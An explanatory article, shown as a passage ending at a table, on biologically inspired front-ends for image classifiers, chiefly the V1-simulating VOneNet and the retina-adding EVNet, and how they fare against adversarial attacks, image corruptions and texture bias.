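# Biologically inspired front-ends, foveation and peripheral vision in neural network models

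## How does human vision differ from an image classifier?

Biologically inspired vision models are artificial neural networks that include some feature of the eye or the brain's visual system. Most are image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "tabby cat". The borrowed feature may be a first stage that imitates early vision, sampling that is sharp at one point and coarse around it, a periphery that keeps only the texture of a scene, or a sequence of glimpses instead of a single look. Neuroscientists build these networks to model sight, while engineers build them because ordinary classifiers fail on pictures that people recognize easily, even though they beat people on some standard tests.

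### From the eye to the cortex

Light falls on the retina, the layer of receptors and nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina's signal passes to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay deep in the brain, and on to the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process input from the eyes. Object recognition depends mostly on the ventral stream, a route that continues from V1 through areas V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex.

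The early stages of human vision already do a good deal of computing. *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) reduces the work of the retina and LGN to a short chain of equations. The first step, light adaptation, subtracts the image's average brightness from each pixel, then divides by that average. A patch 20% brighter than average therefore gives 0.2 in both dim light and sunshine. Using a single average is a simplification, because a real retina adapts region by region. In the second step, centre-surround filtering, each cell adds up the light in a small disc and subtracts the light from a wider area around it, so it responds weakly to an even surface and strongly to a spot or an edge. Contrast normalisation then divides each response by the amount of contrast nearby, which keeps responses in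 high-contrast regions from overwhelming those in low-contrast ones. Two types of cell do all this in parallel. P cells compare colours, such as red against green, and M cells respond only to brightness.

V1 cells respond to edges and lines at a particular orientation. A simple cell responds only when the edge is at a precise position, while a complex cell responds to it anywhere within a small region. Researchers usually model these cells with Gabor filters, which are striped patches that fade at their edges. V1 is also noisy. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, note that the number of electrical spikes a cell fires varies between showings of the same picture, with a variance about equal to the mean.

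Further along the visual pathway, cells cover more of the scene and respond to more complicated things. A cell's receptive field, the patch of the scene that can drive it, grows roughly 2.5-fold at each stage, according to *Enhanced HMAX model with feedforward feature learning for multiclass categorization*. Cells at the end of the pathway respond to whole objects or faces, and keep responding when the object moves, turns or changes size. This processing is fast enough that people and macaques recognise objects accurately when shown them for less than 100 milliseconds, according to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*.

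### The fovea, the periphery and the moving eye

A camera sensor has the same density of pixels everywhere, but the density of receptors in the retina varies. *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision* (Stewart, Valsecchi and Schütz, 2020) traces this difference through the whole visual system. Cones, the receptors for daylight and colour, are densest in the fovea, a small pit at the centre of gaze, and thin out towards the periphery, the rest of the retina. Many receptors in the periphery share one output cell, whereas a receptor in the fovea may have its own.

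The visual cortex, like the retina, is weighted toward the center of gaze. According to *Patterning and Development of Photoreceptors in the Human Retina*, the central fovea makes up about 0.01% of the retina's area but occupies 8 to 10% of the visual cortex. Vision scientists measure distance from the point of gaze, called eccentricity, in degrees of visual angle. A thumb's width at arm's length spans about two degrees. The central 5 degrees take up about 40% of the visual cortex. The amount of cortex per degree, called cortical magnification, falls with eccentricity.

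Acuity, the ability to resolve fine detail, falls with distance from the point of gaze. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual acuity and stereopsis across the parafoveal and perifoveal retina*, had 35 young adults fix their gaze on one point and report which way a letter E was facing away from that point, with other marks on either side of the letter. The median participant needed letters about 2.5 times the standard size for normal sight at 2.5 degrees from the point of gaze, and about 16 times that standard size at 15 degrees.

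Peripheral vision is blurred and also suffers from crowding, in which people fail to recognise an object when others are close to it. Stewart and colleagues describe what remains as a texture-like perception, in which people have access to the overall statistics of a region but only limited access to its individual elements. Few people notice any of this, partly because their eyes keep moving. The eyes make about three quick jumps, or saccades, each second and rest for 200 to 300 milliseconds between them, according to *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*. Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simulated Cortical Magnification Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* that looking at an object also increases the processing it receives relative to its background, which matters for some of the failures below.

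### What a network does with an image

An image classifier's input is a grid of numbers. A common size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides a set of small filters, each a square of weights, across this grid. At every position, the network multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the products, which gives a map of where that filter's pattern occurs. The network sets negative values to zero, merges neighbouring values to shrink the map, and repeats the process on the result through many layers. The last layer gives a score for each possible label.

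A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, typically 196 of them at 16 by 16 pixels each, and converts each patch into a list of numbers with a code for its position. In each layer, a step called attention then updates every patch with a weighted mixture of all the others. Information can therefore cross the whole image in the first layer, whereas in a CNN it spreads outwards layer by layer.

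In both types, the weights start out random. During training, the network labels an image, compares its output with the correct label, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. ImageNet, the usual training set for this work, has 1,000 categories and more than a million photographs. The first layer's filters are learned rather than designed by hand, so they are whatever helped to predict the labels. Training tends to produce some filters that detect oriented edges, but Dapello and colleagues found that a bank of filters drawn from measurements of monkey V1 was considerably more varied than the learned ones.

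The first layer also samples the whole image with evenly spaced filters or patches. A standard network processes the image once and has no centre of gaze.

### Where classifiers fail, and how researchers score the failures

The basic measure of an image classifier is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images whose top-scoring label is correct. Much of the research in this area uses ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN from 2015, as its baseline, and Piper and colleagues measured its clean accuracy on ImageNet at 75.4%. Stronger classifiers have existed for years, but ResNet-50 remains useful because so many papers modify it that their results can be compared.

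**Common corruptions.** People recognise a dog through falling snow or in an out-of-focus photograph. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C to measure how well classifiers handle such images. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy compression. Accuracy under corruption is the average over all 75 versions, and Piper and colleagues measured about 39% for ResNet-50.

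Hendrycks and Dietterich preferred to measure errors on corrupted images relative to those of AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. On that scale, AlexNet scores 100 and ResNet-50 scores 76.7. But when they measured how far each network's accuracy fell from its accuracy on clean images, they found almost no improvement. ResNet-50 did better on corrupted images because it did better on all images. A lower corruption score can therefore reflect better overall accuracy rather than greater robustness.

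**Adversarial perturbations.** An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes to cause an error, unlike a corruption, which is accidental. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found that changes people could hardly perceive made networks misclassify images, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a network classifies a picture of a panda as a "gibbon" after each input value is changed by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

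In their explanation, a layer adds up its inputs multiplied by weights. If an attacker shifts every one of n inputs by an amount ε, each in the direction that raises the total, the total moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 150,528 inputs, an ε of 0.007 and an m of 0.01, the total moves by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and would typically move the total by about 0.03. This is why a network can tolerate faint noise and still fail under an equally faint attack, and why corruption scores, which are averages, are a poor guide to the worst case.

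The standard test is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) proposed as the strongest attack of its kind in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then moves every pixel a tiny step in that direction. Any pixel that has moved more than a fixed limit from its original value is reset to that limit, and the procedure repeats, often dozens of times. This is a white-box attack because it requires the network's internal weights. A black-box attack does not use those weights and may, for instance, compute the change on a substitute network. It is usually weaker. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks kept 46% accuracy on small images under the white-box version and 64% under the black-box one.

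A PGD score can only be interpreted alongside the limit on how much the attack may change each pixel, measured here on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Piper and colleagues found that ResNet-50 kept 23.4% accuracy at a limit of 1/1020 and 0.4% at 1/255. The larger limit is one brightness step in an 8-bit image, and the smaller is a quarter of a step, which an ordinary image file could not store. Dapello and colleagues had adopted 1/1020 because it separated the scores of ordinary networks, so it is useful for comparing them but is a poor measure of their safety against a real attacker.

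**Reliance on texture.** In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant". Human volunteers saw such images for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and then picked one of 16 categories. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

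Shape bias summarises the outcome:

shape bias = shape decisions ÷ (shape decisions + texture decisions)

Shape bias is the percentage of shape answers among all the shape and texture answers given to conflict images. If a network classes 300 of 1,000 conflict images by shape, 500 by texture and 200 as something else, its shape bias is 300/800, or 37.5%. A network that gave 30 shape answers, 50 texture answers and 920 of neither would also score 37.5%, so the percentage should be reported with the number of shape and texture answers. People scored 95.9% in the experiment and ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. Piper and colleagues later got 18.8% for a ResNet-50 they trained themselves, which suggests that gaps of three or four points between papers mean little.

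**Shortcuts.** Reliance on texture is one example of a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that does well on standard test data but fails under more demanding conditions. A classifier may recognise cows on pasture but miss a cow on a beach, because grass predicted "cow" in training. One system that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token in the image, and how common pneumonia was there. People also use context but depend on it much less.

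No single score measures how much a network relies on shortcuts, because a researcher has to guess each shortcut and then build images in which it leads to the wrong label. Changing a network's structure can remove a shortcut without any change to the data, as a toy example in the same paper illustrates. A simple network learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the frame, because position happened to match the label in training. A convolutional network could not have done so, since it applies the same filters everywhere.

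### Four borrowed ideas and the test they face

Biologically inspired designs aim for the same effect by borrowing from the structure of the visual system. An early-vision front-end replaces the learned first layer with fixed filters modelled on V1 or the retina, and is meant to filter out fragile detail before the trained layers can depend on it. Foveated sampling devotes most of the network's input to one point, which ought to favour the object over its background. A texture-like periphery keeps the statistics of the surroundings but discards their exact arrangement, and it is hard to predict whether this would reduce or increase a network's reliance on texture. A glimpse-based network processes several locations in turn and combines the results.

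Any of these could raise a score without bringing the network closer to human vision. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, shows how easily that happens. Piper and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained this way with an ordinary one. Adversarial training raised accuracy averaged over a range of attacks from 8.3% to 31.3%, but lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 39.1% to 32.5% and on clean images from 75.4% to 62.4%. People handle all three kinds of image. A design that had captured something of human vision should therefore help with failures it wasn't tuned for, and its remaining errors should tend to be on the same images that people get wrong.

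## How does a front-end modelled on the visual cortex work?

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean and corrupted images and takes far more computation than ordinary training. VOneNet, which Dapello and colleagues introduced in 2020, aims to get the same resistance to attack from the structure of the network. It replaces the first block of a standard CNN with a fixed simulation of V1, and the rest of the network is trained normally, without attacked images.

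### The correlation behind the design

The design grew out of a comparison of 30 publicly available CNNs. Dapello and colleagues measured how well each network predicted the recorded responses of 102 V1 cells in macaque monkeys to 450 images of textures and visual noise. To predict one cell, they fitted a weighted sum of the units in a single layer of the network to the cell's responses to 90% of the images, then tested that sum on the other 10%. The score, called explained variance, is the share of the cell's variation from image to image that the sum predicts, after a correction for how inconsistently the cell responds to the same image.

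They then attacked every network with PGD, using changes far too small for a person to notice. They ran the attack with three kinds of limit and averaged the results. One limit capped the change to any single pixel value at 1/1020, and the other two capped the overall size of the change across the image.

The networks that predicted V1 better also kept more of their accuracy under attack. The correlation was r = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. It was still 0.82 when the attacks were four times as strong. Three of the 30 networks were adversarially trained, and without them the correlation was 0.73.

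A correlation like this does not show what causes what. The three adversarially trained networks predicted V1 better than any of the others, although nobody had put any knowledge of the brain into them. Resistance to attack may make a network more like V1, or some third property may produce both. A more direct test is to build a model of V1 into a network and check whether the network becomes more resistant.

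### From pixels to simulated V1 responses

The simulated V1, which its designers call the VOneBlock, starts with a bank of Gabor filters. Each filter is a square of weights, and the formula gives the weight at horizontal position x and vertical position y, measured from the filter's centre:

G(x, y) = 1/(2πσ₁σ₂) × exp[−½(u²/σ₁² + v²/σ₂²)] × cos(2πfu + φ)

Here u = x cos θ + y sin θ and v = −x sin θ + y cos θ. These are positions measured along axes rotated by the angle θ, so that u runs across the stripes and v runs along them. The cosine produces the stripes. Its spatial frequency f sets the number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle, and its phase φ shifts the stripes sideways. The exponential term fades the stripes out smoothly towards the edges. Its widths, σ₁ = n₁/f and σ₂ = n₂/f, are multiples of one stripe cycle, so filters for finer detail are usually smaller.

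Dapello and colleagues assumed that a 224-pixel image spans 8 degrees, which gives 28 pixels per degree. A filter with f = 2 cycles per degree then repeats its light-dark pattern every 14 pixels. With n₁ = 0.5, the hill has a standard deviation of 7 pixels across the stripes. The finest filters, at 5.6 cycles per degree, repeat every 5 pixels. The 8-degree span is a modelling choice, because a photograph has no fixed size in the visual field. For Tiny ImageNet, a set of smaller pictures, *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) used 2 degrees, on the grounds that such pictures cover a narrower part of a scene.

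VOneNet sets its filters at random before training begins, and they never change. Their orientations, spatial frequencies and shapes come from distributions that physiologists measured in macaque V1, while the phase is equally likely to take any value. The shape figures n₁ and n₂ come from a joint distribution, so the model reproduces the combinations found in real cells. Each filter covers 25 by 25 pixels, against 7 by 7 in ResNet-50, which leaves room for much coarser stripes. Each filter processes only the red, green or blue values of the image, so unlike P cells, no filter compares colours.

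The front-end's 512 filters each move across the image in steps of 4 pixels, giving 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions and about 1.6 million responses per image.

Half of the 512 channels behave like simple cells, keeping positive filter responses and setting negative ones to zero. The other half behave like complex cells. Each of these uses a pair of Gabor filters that are identical except that their stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, and its output is √(a² + b²)/√2, where a and b are the responses of the two filters.

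Simple and complex cells respond differently to a grating, a plain pattern of stripes. Suppose the grating's orientation and spacing match the filter, and the filter's response is 1 when the stripes line up exactly. Shifting the grating by a quarter of a cycle lowers the simple cell's response to about 0. After half a cycle the raw response is −1, which the rule also turns into 0. In the complex cell, the second filter's response grows as the first one's shrinks, so the sum of their squares stays close to 1 and the output stays close to 0.71 wherever the stripes fall. Dapello and colleagues sent the outputs of both types to the later layers because simple cells, once thought to be only an intermediate step towards complex cells, turned out to supply most of V1's output to V2.

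The last stage imitates the variability of V1 cells by adding Gaussian noise to each response, with variance equal to that response. This requires responses on the scale of spike counts, so the model first rescales them to match the average V1 cell, which fires 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds when an image is present and 0.073 when none is. After adding the noise, the model reverses the rescaling.

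A mean of 0.324 implies a standard deviation of √0.324, or about 0.57, so the noise in a typical unit is almost twice the size of the response. The noisy value falls below zero more than a quarter of the time, although a spike count can't be negative. The noise is independent from unit to unit, so averaging over many units reduces it. Averaging 100 units with the same mean response lowers the standard deviation to 0.057, and averaging about 310 lowers it to a tenth of the response. The later layers therefore can't rely on single units and have to learn features that pool many of them.

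A longer time window gives more spikes and relatively less noise. At 200 milliseconds the mean response is 1.38 spikes, with a standard deviation of 1.17. Physiologists haven't settled how long the brain integrates V1 responses. Dapello and colleagues tried windows from 25 to 200 milliseconds and found only small effects. They chose the shortest for its slightly greater resistance to attack rather than on physiological grounds.

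A trained transition layer then connects the simulated V1 to the rest of the network, which is a standard ResNet-50 from its second block onward. At each position, the layer compresses the 512 responses into the 64 values that the second block takes as input, using weighted sums with 512 × 64 = 32,768 learned weights. Dapello and colleagues also attached the same front-end to AlexNet and to CORnet-S, a CNN that imitates the areas of the ventral stream.

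The finished block explained 37.5% of the variance in the V1 recordings, more than any CNN with ordinary training and about the middle of the range for the adversarially trained networks. The measured parameters contributed to this. A Gabor bank with parameters from an earlier study of V1 explained only 29.6%.

### Accuracy against the plain network

Dapello and colleagues compared four versions of ResNet-50. One of the two comparison networks had adversarial training in which each pixel value could change by at most 4/255. The other was trained on pictures repainted in other textures and on noise from a second network, which learns to generate the noise that confuses the classifier most. The attack score is the average over six PGD attacks, with two strengths for each of three kinds of limit on the change to the image. The corruption score comes from ImageNet-C.

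| Version of ResNet-50 | White-box attacks | Corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.4% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| Adversarial training | 52.3% | 32.3% | 62.4% |
| Noise training | 17.3% | 52.6% | 74.1% |
| VOneNet | 51.1% | 40.0% | 71.7% |

VOneNet was almost as accurate under attack as the adversarially trained network and 9.3 percentage points more accurate on clean images, without extra training computation. AlexNet and CORnet-S also became substantially more accurate under attack with the same front-end.

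VOneNet gained 1.2 points on corruptions, compared with 13.8 for noise training. Dapello and colleagues also averaged the attack and corruption results into a combined score, on which VOneNet came first with 45.6%, 18 points above the plain network. About 97% of that gain came from the attacks. Noise training would be better for someone who cares mainly about snow, blur and camera noise, and it would also lose less accuracy on clean images.

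The corruption average also hides large gains and losses on individual corruptions. VOneNet raised accuracy on pixelated images from 47.0% to 63.3%, on glass blur (the distortion of a frosted pane) from 26.1% to 35.7%, and on random pixel noise by 5 to 7.4 points. It lowered accuracy on seven of the 15 corruptions, including fog (from 43.6% to 30.1%) and low contrast (from 38.8% to 28.5%).

The noise rule probably causes the losses in fog and at low contrast. If a response is R, its noise has a standard deviation of √R, so the signal-to-noise ratio is also √R. Fog that cuts a response to a quarter of its size therefore halves the ratio. Removing the noise and retraining the network raised accuracy by 12.0 points in fog and 10.0 points at low contrast, which recovered almost all the accuracy VOneNet had lost on those two corruptions.

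### Which parts do the work

To find the source of the robustness, Dapello and colleagues trained six altered versions from scratch, each with one component missing or changed. When they removed simple or complex cells, they replaced them with the other type, which kept the number of channels at 512.

| Change to VOneNet | White-box attacks | Corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor parameters sampled uniformly | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
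| No fine filters (above 2 cycles per degree) | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No coarse filters (below 2 cycles per degree) | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

The figures are changes in percentage points from the complete VOneNet. Noise provides nearly all the protection against attack. Without it, VOneNet would score about 20.5% under attack, only four points above the plain ResNet-50. Removing the noise would also slightly improve accuracy on both corrupted and clean images.

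Simple cells mattered most for robustness to image corruptions. Removing them lowered accuracy on all 15 corruption types, with the largest drop, 9 points, on frost. Complex cells mattered mainly under adversarial attack. Removing the fine filters lowered accuracy on clean images but raised it on noisy and blurred ones, an early hint that part of the front-end's benefit might come from discarding fine detail.

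Adding the same V1-style noise after the first block of a plain ResNet-50 improved robustness, but by less than half as much as the full VOneBlock did. The VOneBlock's Gabor filters and cell types added little without the noise, so the 35-point gain depended on combining the two.

VOneNet versions with more channels, up to 1,024, did better on clean and corrupted images, but those with only 64 or 128 channels resisted attacks best. VOneNet's resistance therefore can't come simply from having a wider first layer than ResNet-50. The narrower versions may resist attacks better because fewer units average away less of the noise.

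In the uniform sampling row, replacing the measured V1 distributions with an even spread over the same range barely changed the network's results, and its resistance to the strongest single-pixel attack rose by 3 points. On this evidence, a broad set of Gabor filters would be enough and the monkey data would be unnecessary, which is a problem for a biological account.

Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, reached a different conclusion about corruptions. They used a smaller network, ResNet-18, on Tiny ImageNet, removed the noise, and trained each version four times. The version with uniformly sampled filters was 8.72% less accurate on corrupted images, in relative terms, than the version with measured distributions, and did worse on all 15 corruption types. The plain ResNet-18 fell in between. The drop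 in the original experiment was under 3% in relative terms, though the noise may have masked some of the difference. Barbulescu and colleagues traced the gap to filters that combine very fine stripes with a very small area. These filters give the strongest responses, and uniform sampling produces many of them while the measured distributions contain few. Matching V1 may therefore help by leaving these filters out.

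### How noise can create false robustness

A white-box attack uses the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the network's error. In a noisy network, the gradient changes on each run because the noise changes. Suppose that brightening a pixel truly raises the error by 1 unit, but each measurement of this effect includes noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single run then gives the right direction only about 63% of the time. An attack that relies on single runs takes many steps in the wrong direction, so the network looks robust even though a small harmful change to the image exists.

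Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this problem was. Of the nine published defences they examined, seven relied on gradients that were random, broken or otherwise useless to an attacker. Better attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many draws of the randomness, so that the attack targeted the network's expected behaviour. In the example above, averaging ten runs raises the chance of getting the direction right to about 85%. One defence that randomly switched off units fell to 0% accuracy under attack.

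Dapello and colleagues built this remedy into their tests. They replaced true spike counts with a smooth bell curve, because whole-number counts would have blocked the gradient, and ran every attack through the V1 block to the pixels. At each of 64 steps they averaged ten gradients. At the 1/255 limit this lowered VOneNet's accuracy from 36.4% to 30.3%, so the noise had made the simpler attack less effective. They then searched for a better step size and averaged up to 128 gradients on a sample of 500 images, which brought accuracy down to 26.0%, compared with 0.8% for the plain ResNet-50. Raising the number of steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy by only another half a point.

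They also looked for the usual signs of a masked gradient. According to Athalye and colleagues, these include a single-step attack beating a multi-step one and accuracy staying above zero however large the permitted change. VOneNet showed neither sign, as more steps made the attack more effective and stronger attacks drove accuracy to zero.

Turning the noise off gives a sharper test, because random gradients can no longer interfere with the attack. Dapello and colleagues trained a VOneNet with noise, then removed the noise during both the attack and classification. The network kept more than half of its gain over the plain ResNet-50. The back-end must therefore have learned features during training that are harder to attack, and the noise adds further protection when it is on. Accuracy on the noise-free network was nearly the same under PGD as under a different attack, which searches along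 the boundary between two labels instead of moving in the direction that increases the error.

These checks make it unlikely that VOneNet's robustness comes mostly from masked gradients, though they can't rule out some masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the usual symptoms of masking don't always appear, so a noisy model can pass every check and still get much of its score from masked gradients. The comparison with the noise switched off is stronger evidence, because it removes the randomness instead of looking for symptoms of masking.

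### What happens under stronger attacks

The VOneNet experiments set low limits on attacks, at most 1/255 for a single pixel value. At equal accuracy, VOneNet withstood changes about four times as large as the plain ResNet-50 did, but a limit of 4/255 still brought it close to chance. The adversarially trained network had trained at 4/255, so its near-tie with VOneNet holds only for the mild attacks that make up the average.

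Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the comparison with a perturbation limit of 8/255, which is common for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 categories. They joined the VOneBlock to a three-layer CNN. This network and an adversarially trained one both scored about 58% on clean images, but under PGD attack the VOneBlock network scored 9.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and the adversarially trained one scored 31.5%. With the noise removed, the VOneBlock network scored less than 1% under attack.

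In the same experiments, the VOneBlock network kept 27.6% accuracy under a standard collection of automated attacks, well above its accuracy under PGD. The collection is a tougher test and should lower accuracy, so the higher score probably means that the noise disrupted those attacks. The PGD result is therefore safer to quote.

CIFAR-10 isn't an ideal test of VOneNet, because its images are only 32 pixels wide, while the original design assumed 224, and a three-layer back-end has little capacity to pool noisy responses. Still, Su and Kempe found that a front-end built without any monkey data did better under the same conditions. It used a fixed bank of wavelets, which are small wave-shaped filters at several scales, and added noise of equal strength to every unit. With moderate noise, this network's accuracy was 20.7% under PGD and 56.3% on clean images. With twice the noise, it was 24.8%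 and 46.1%.

### How the noise protects the network

Noise can protect a network even from an attacker who averages the gradients. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up from several of the same researchers, treats a noisy network's responses to one image as a cloud of points, since the network produces a slightly different point each time it processes the image. A weak attack moves the cloud a little, and if the cloud is wide enough, the attacked points fall among the clean ones. The later layers have learned to give all of those points the same label.

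To check this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the clean points from the attacked ones. It did poorly when the attack was weak and improved as the attack grew stronger and the network's accuracy fell. Adversarially trained networks kept the range of responses to slightly altered images small from one layer to the next, whereas in VOneNet that range grew.

When later layers average many units to recover the image from the noise, they can also recover the attack. Suppose that an attack shifts each V1 unit's response by 0.05 spikes. A typical unit has noise of 0.57 spikes, which hides the shift. But if a later layer averages 1,000 units that have all shifted the same way, the noise drops to 0.018 spikes, and the shift is nearly three times as large as the noise.

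More noise would hide larger attacks, but it also makes the clouds of responses to different objects overlap, which lowers clean accuracy. Dapello, Feather and colleagues found that resistance to attack peaked at a middle level of noise, both in image networks and in a network that recognised spoken words. In VOneNet's V1-like noise, the variance equals the unit's mean response. When they replaced it with noise of the same size for every unit, the network was only marginally less robust, so the most specifically biological part of the noise contributes little.

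VOneNet also leaves out the tendency of neighbouring cells in a real cortex to fluctuate together. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such correlated noise in small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The study measured how an attack changed the responses in one layer, then added noise with the same pattern of joint changes and retrained the layers above. Against a strong attack, correlated noise in the second layer kept accuracy at 55%, compared with 24% for independent noise of the same overall strength and 0% with no noise. In the first layer, the closest match to VOneNet's arrangement, the advantage mostly disappeared. Against a medium-strength attack, independent noise that varied in size from unit to unit kept accuracy at 56%, and correlated noise kept it at 49%. VOneNet therefore probably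 loses little by treating its units as independent, at least at the front of the network.

### The unresolved link to V1

Dapello and colleagues report that VOneNets with and without noise explain V1 responses about equally well, but their accuracy under attack differs by about 30 points. They describe the relationship between the two measures as "far from resolved". The result suggests that resembling V1 is not enough to explain VOneNet's resistance to attack.

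The way the V1 score works may be part of the answer. It measures how well a network's units predict changes in a cell's response from one image to the next. Adding random noise to a unit leaves its average response to each image the same, so a score of this kind is largely insensitive to the noise. Real V1 cells are noisy, and a measure that compared variability as well as average responses might distinguish the two versions. But the 30 networks in the original comparison mostly had no noise, so noise can't explain why their V1 scores and their accuracy under attack rose together. Something else must link the two in those networks, and VOneNet's large gain doesn't show what it is.

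## What do a simulated retina and closer biological matching add?

VOneNet feeds an image's red, green and blue values straight into its simulated V1. In the brain, the retina and the LGN adjust the signal for brightness, contrast and colour before it reaches V1. Piper and colleagues put a model of those earlier stages in front of the V1 block and called the result EVNet (Early Vision Network). If VOneNet's gains come from its similarity to the brain, a model that copies more of the visual system should do better.

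### From pixels to the signal that reaches V1

The new block has four fixed steps. The first is the light adaptation described earlier, which turns a pixel value x into (x − m)/m, where m is the image average. Piper and colleagues first tried a local average, as in a real retina. But when they fitted the model to recorded cells, the averaging region kept widening until it covered nearly all of the image, so they switched to a single average for the whole image.

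The centre-surround step uses a difference of Gaussians, a narrow hill of weights minus a wider and lower one:

w(x, y) = exp[−(x² + y²)/r₁²] − k × exp[−(x² + y²)/r₂²]

Here x and y are distances from the filter's centre, r₁ and r₂ are the radii of the centre and surround, and k is the height of the surround relative to the centre. EVNet treats a 224-pixel image as 7 degrees wide, or 32 pixels per degree. The P cells have a centre radius of 0.047 degrees (about 1.5 pixels) and a surround radius of 0.224 degrees (about 7 pixels). The M cells are coarser, with a surround radius of about 17 pixels. The model has four channels: three P channels that set red against green, green against red and blue against yellow, and one M channel that carries brightness.

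Contrast normalisation then divides each filter response d by a measure of the contrast around it:

r = d / (c + s)ⁿ

The quantity s is the square root of a weighted sum of d² over the neighbourhood, and c and n are constants. For an M cell, the fitted values are c = 0.19 and n = 0.81. If d and s are both 0.2, the output is 0.43. If the contrast halves, so that both are 0.1, the output falls by 36% to 0.27, whereas without the division it would fall by 50%. For P cells, with c = n = 1, the fall is 45%. This difference matches physiology, since the responses of real M cells level off at high contrast much more than those of P cells.

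The last step adds noise. Responses in the retina and LGN vary less between showings of the same picture than responses in V1 do, so EVNet adds some of the noise at this step and the rest after the V1 block. The total noise at the V1 output has a variance equal to the mean response, as in VOneNet.

Piper and colleagues also made small changes to the V1 block. They extended its filters to 8 cycles per degree, lengthened the time window to 50 milliseconds, and connected each Gabor filter to one of the four retinal channels. The VOneNet they trained for comparison scored 72.9% on clean images, 1.2 points above the original.

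### Fitting the block to recorded cells

VOneNet draws 512 different filters from distributions measured in V1. The retinal block models only the average P cell and the average M cell, so each has to match the average for its cell type closely. Physiologists have published many models of LGN cells, but their formulas are incompatible, so it is hard to copy constants from one study to another. Piper and colleagues instead simulated the physiologists' experiments. They showed the block drifting gratings of different sizes, spacings and contrasts, and derived six properties from its responses. Four are radii describing how far the centre and surround reach. The other two measure how much a large grating suppresses the cell and how early the cell's response levels off as contrast rises.

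An automatic search then adjusted the constants over 640 trials to reduce this error:

error = Σ [log₂(model value / recorded value)]²

A property that is twice or half its recorded value adds 1 to the total. The search matched the centre and surround radii closely. For P cells, the centre radius was 0.041 degrees against a recorded 0.042, and the surround radius was 0.289 against 0.279. The match was much worse for the excitation radius, the size of grating that drives the cell best, at 0.094 degrees against 0.236. Three of the P cell constants also ended up at the top of the range the search allowed, which usually means that a better setting lies outside it. EVNet is therefore only approximately tuned to recorded cells.

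The retinal block made the V1 stage more like real V1. Brain-Score, a public platform that compares networks with recordings from primates, rates how closely a model's cells match real V1 cells on 22 response properties, with 1 as the best score. ResNet-50 scored 0.637, VOneNet 0.754 and EVNet 0.826. Most of EVNet's improvement was in receptive field size and surround suppression, the weakening of a cell's response when a pattern extends beyond its receptive field. EVNet explained slightly less variance than VOneNet (0.364 against 0.375).

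### Accuracy with and without the retina

Piper and colleagues trained each network three times on ImageNet and scored robustness as the unweighted average of three accuracies. The first is measured under 12 PGD attacks, with four strengths for each of three kinds of limit on the size of the image change. The second is measured on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C, and the third on five sets of pictures that show familiar objects in other styles, such as cartoons, drawings and paintings. The networks in the lower half of the table were also trained on images distorted with a method called PRIME.

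| Network | Robustness score | Attacks | Corruptions | Other styles | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26.8% | 8.3% | 39.1% | 33.3% | 75.4% |
| VOneNet | 34.5% | 26.1% | 40.4% | 37.1% | 72.9% |
| EVNet | 36.1% | 28.3% | 41.9% | 38.1% | 70.4% |
| ResNet-50 + PRIME | 36.5% | 14.3% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 76.0% |
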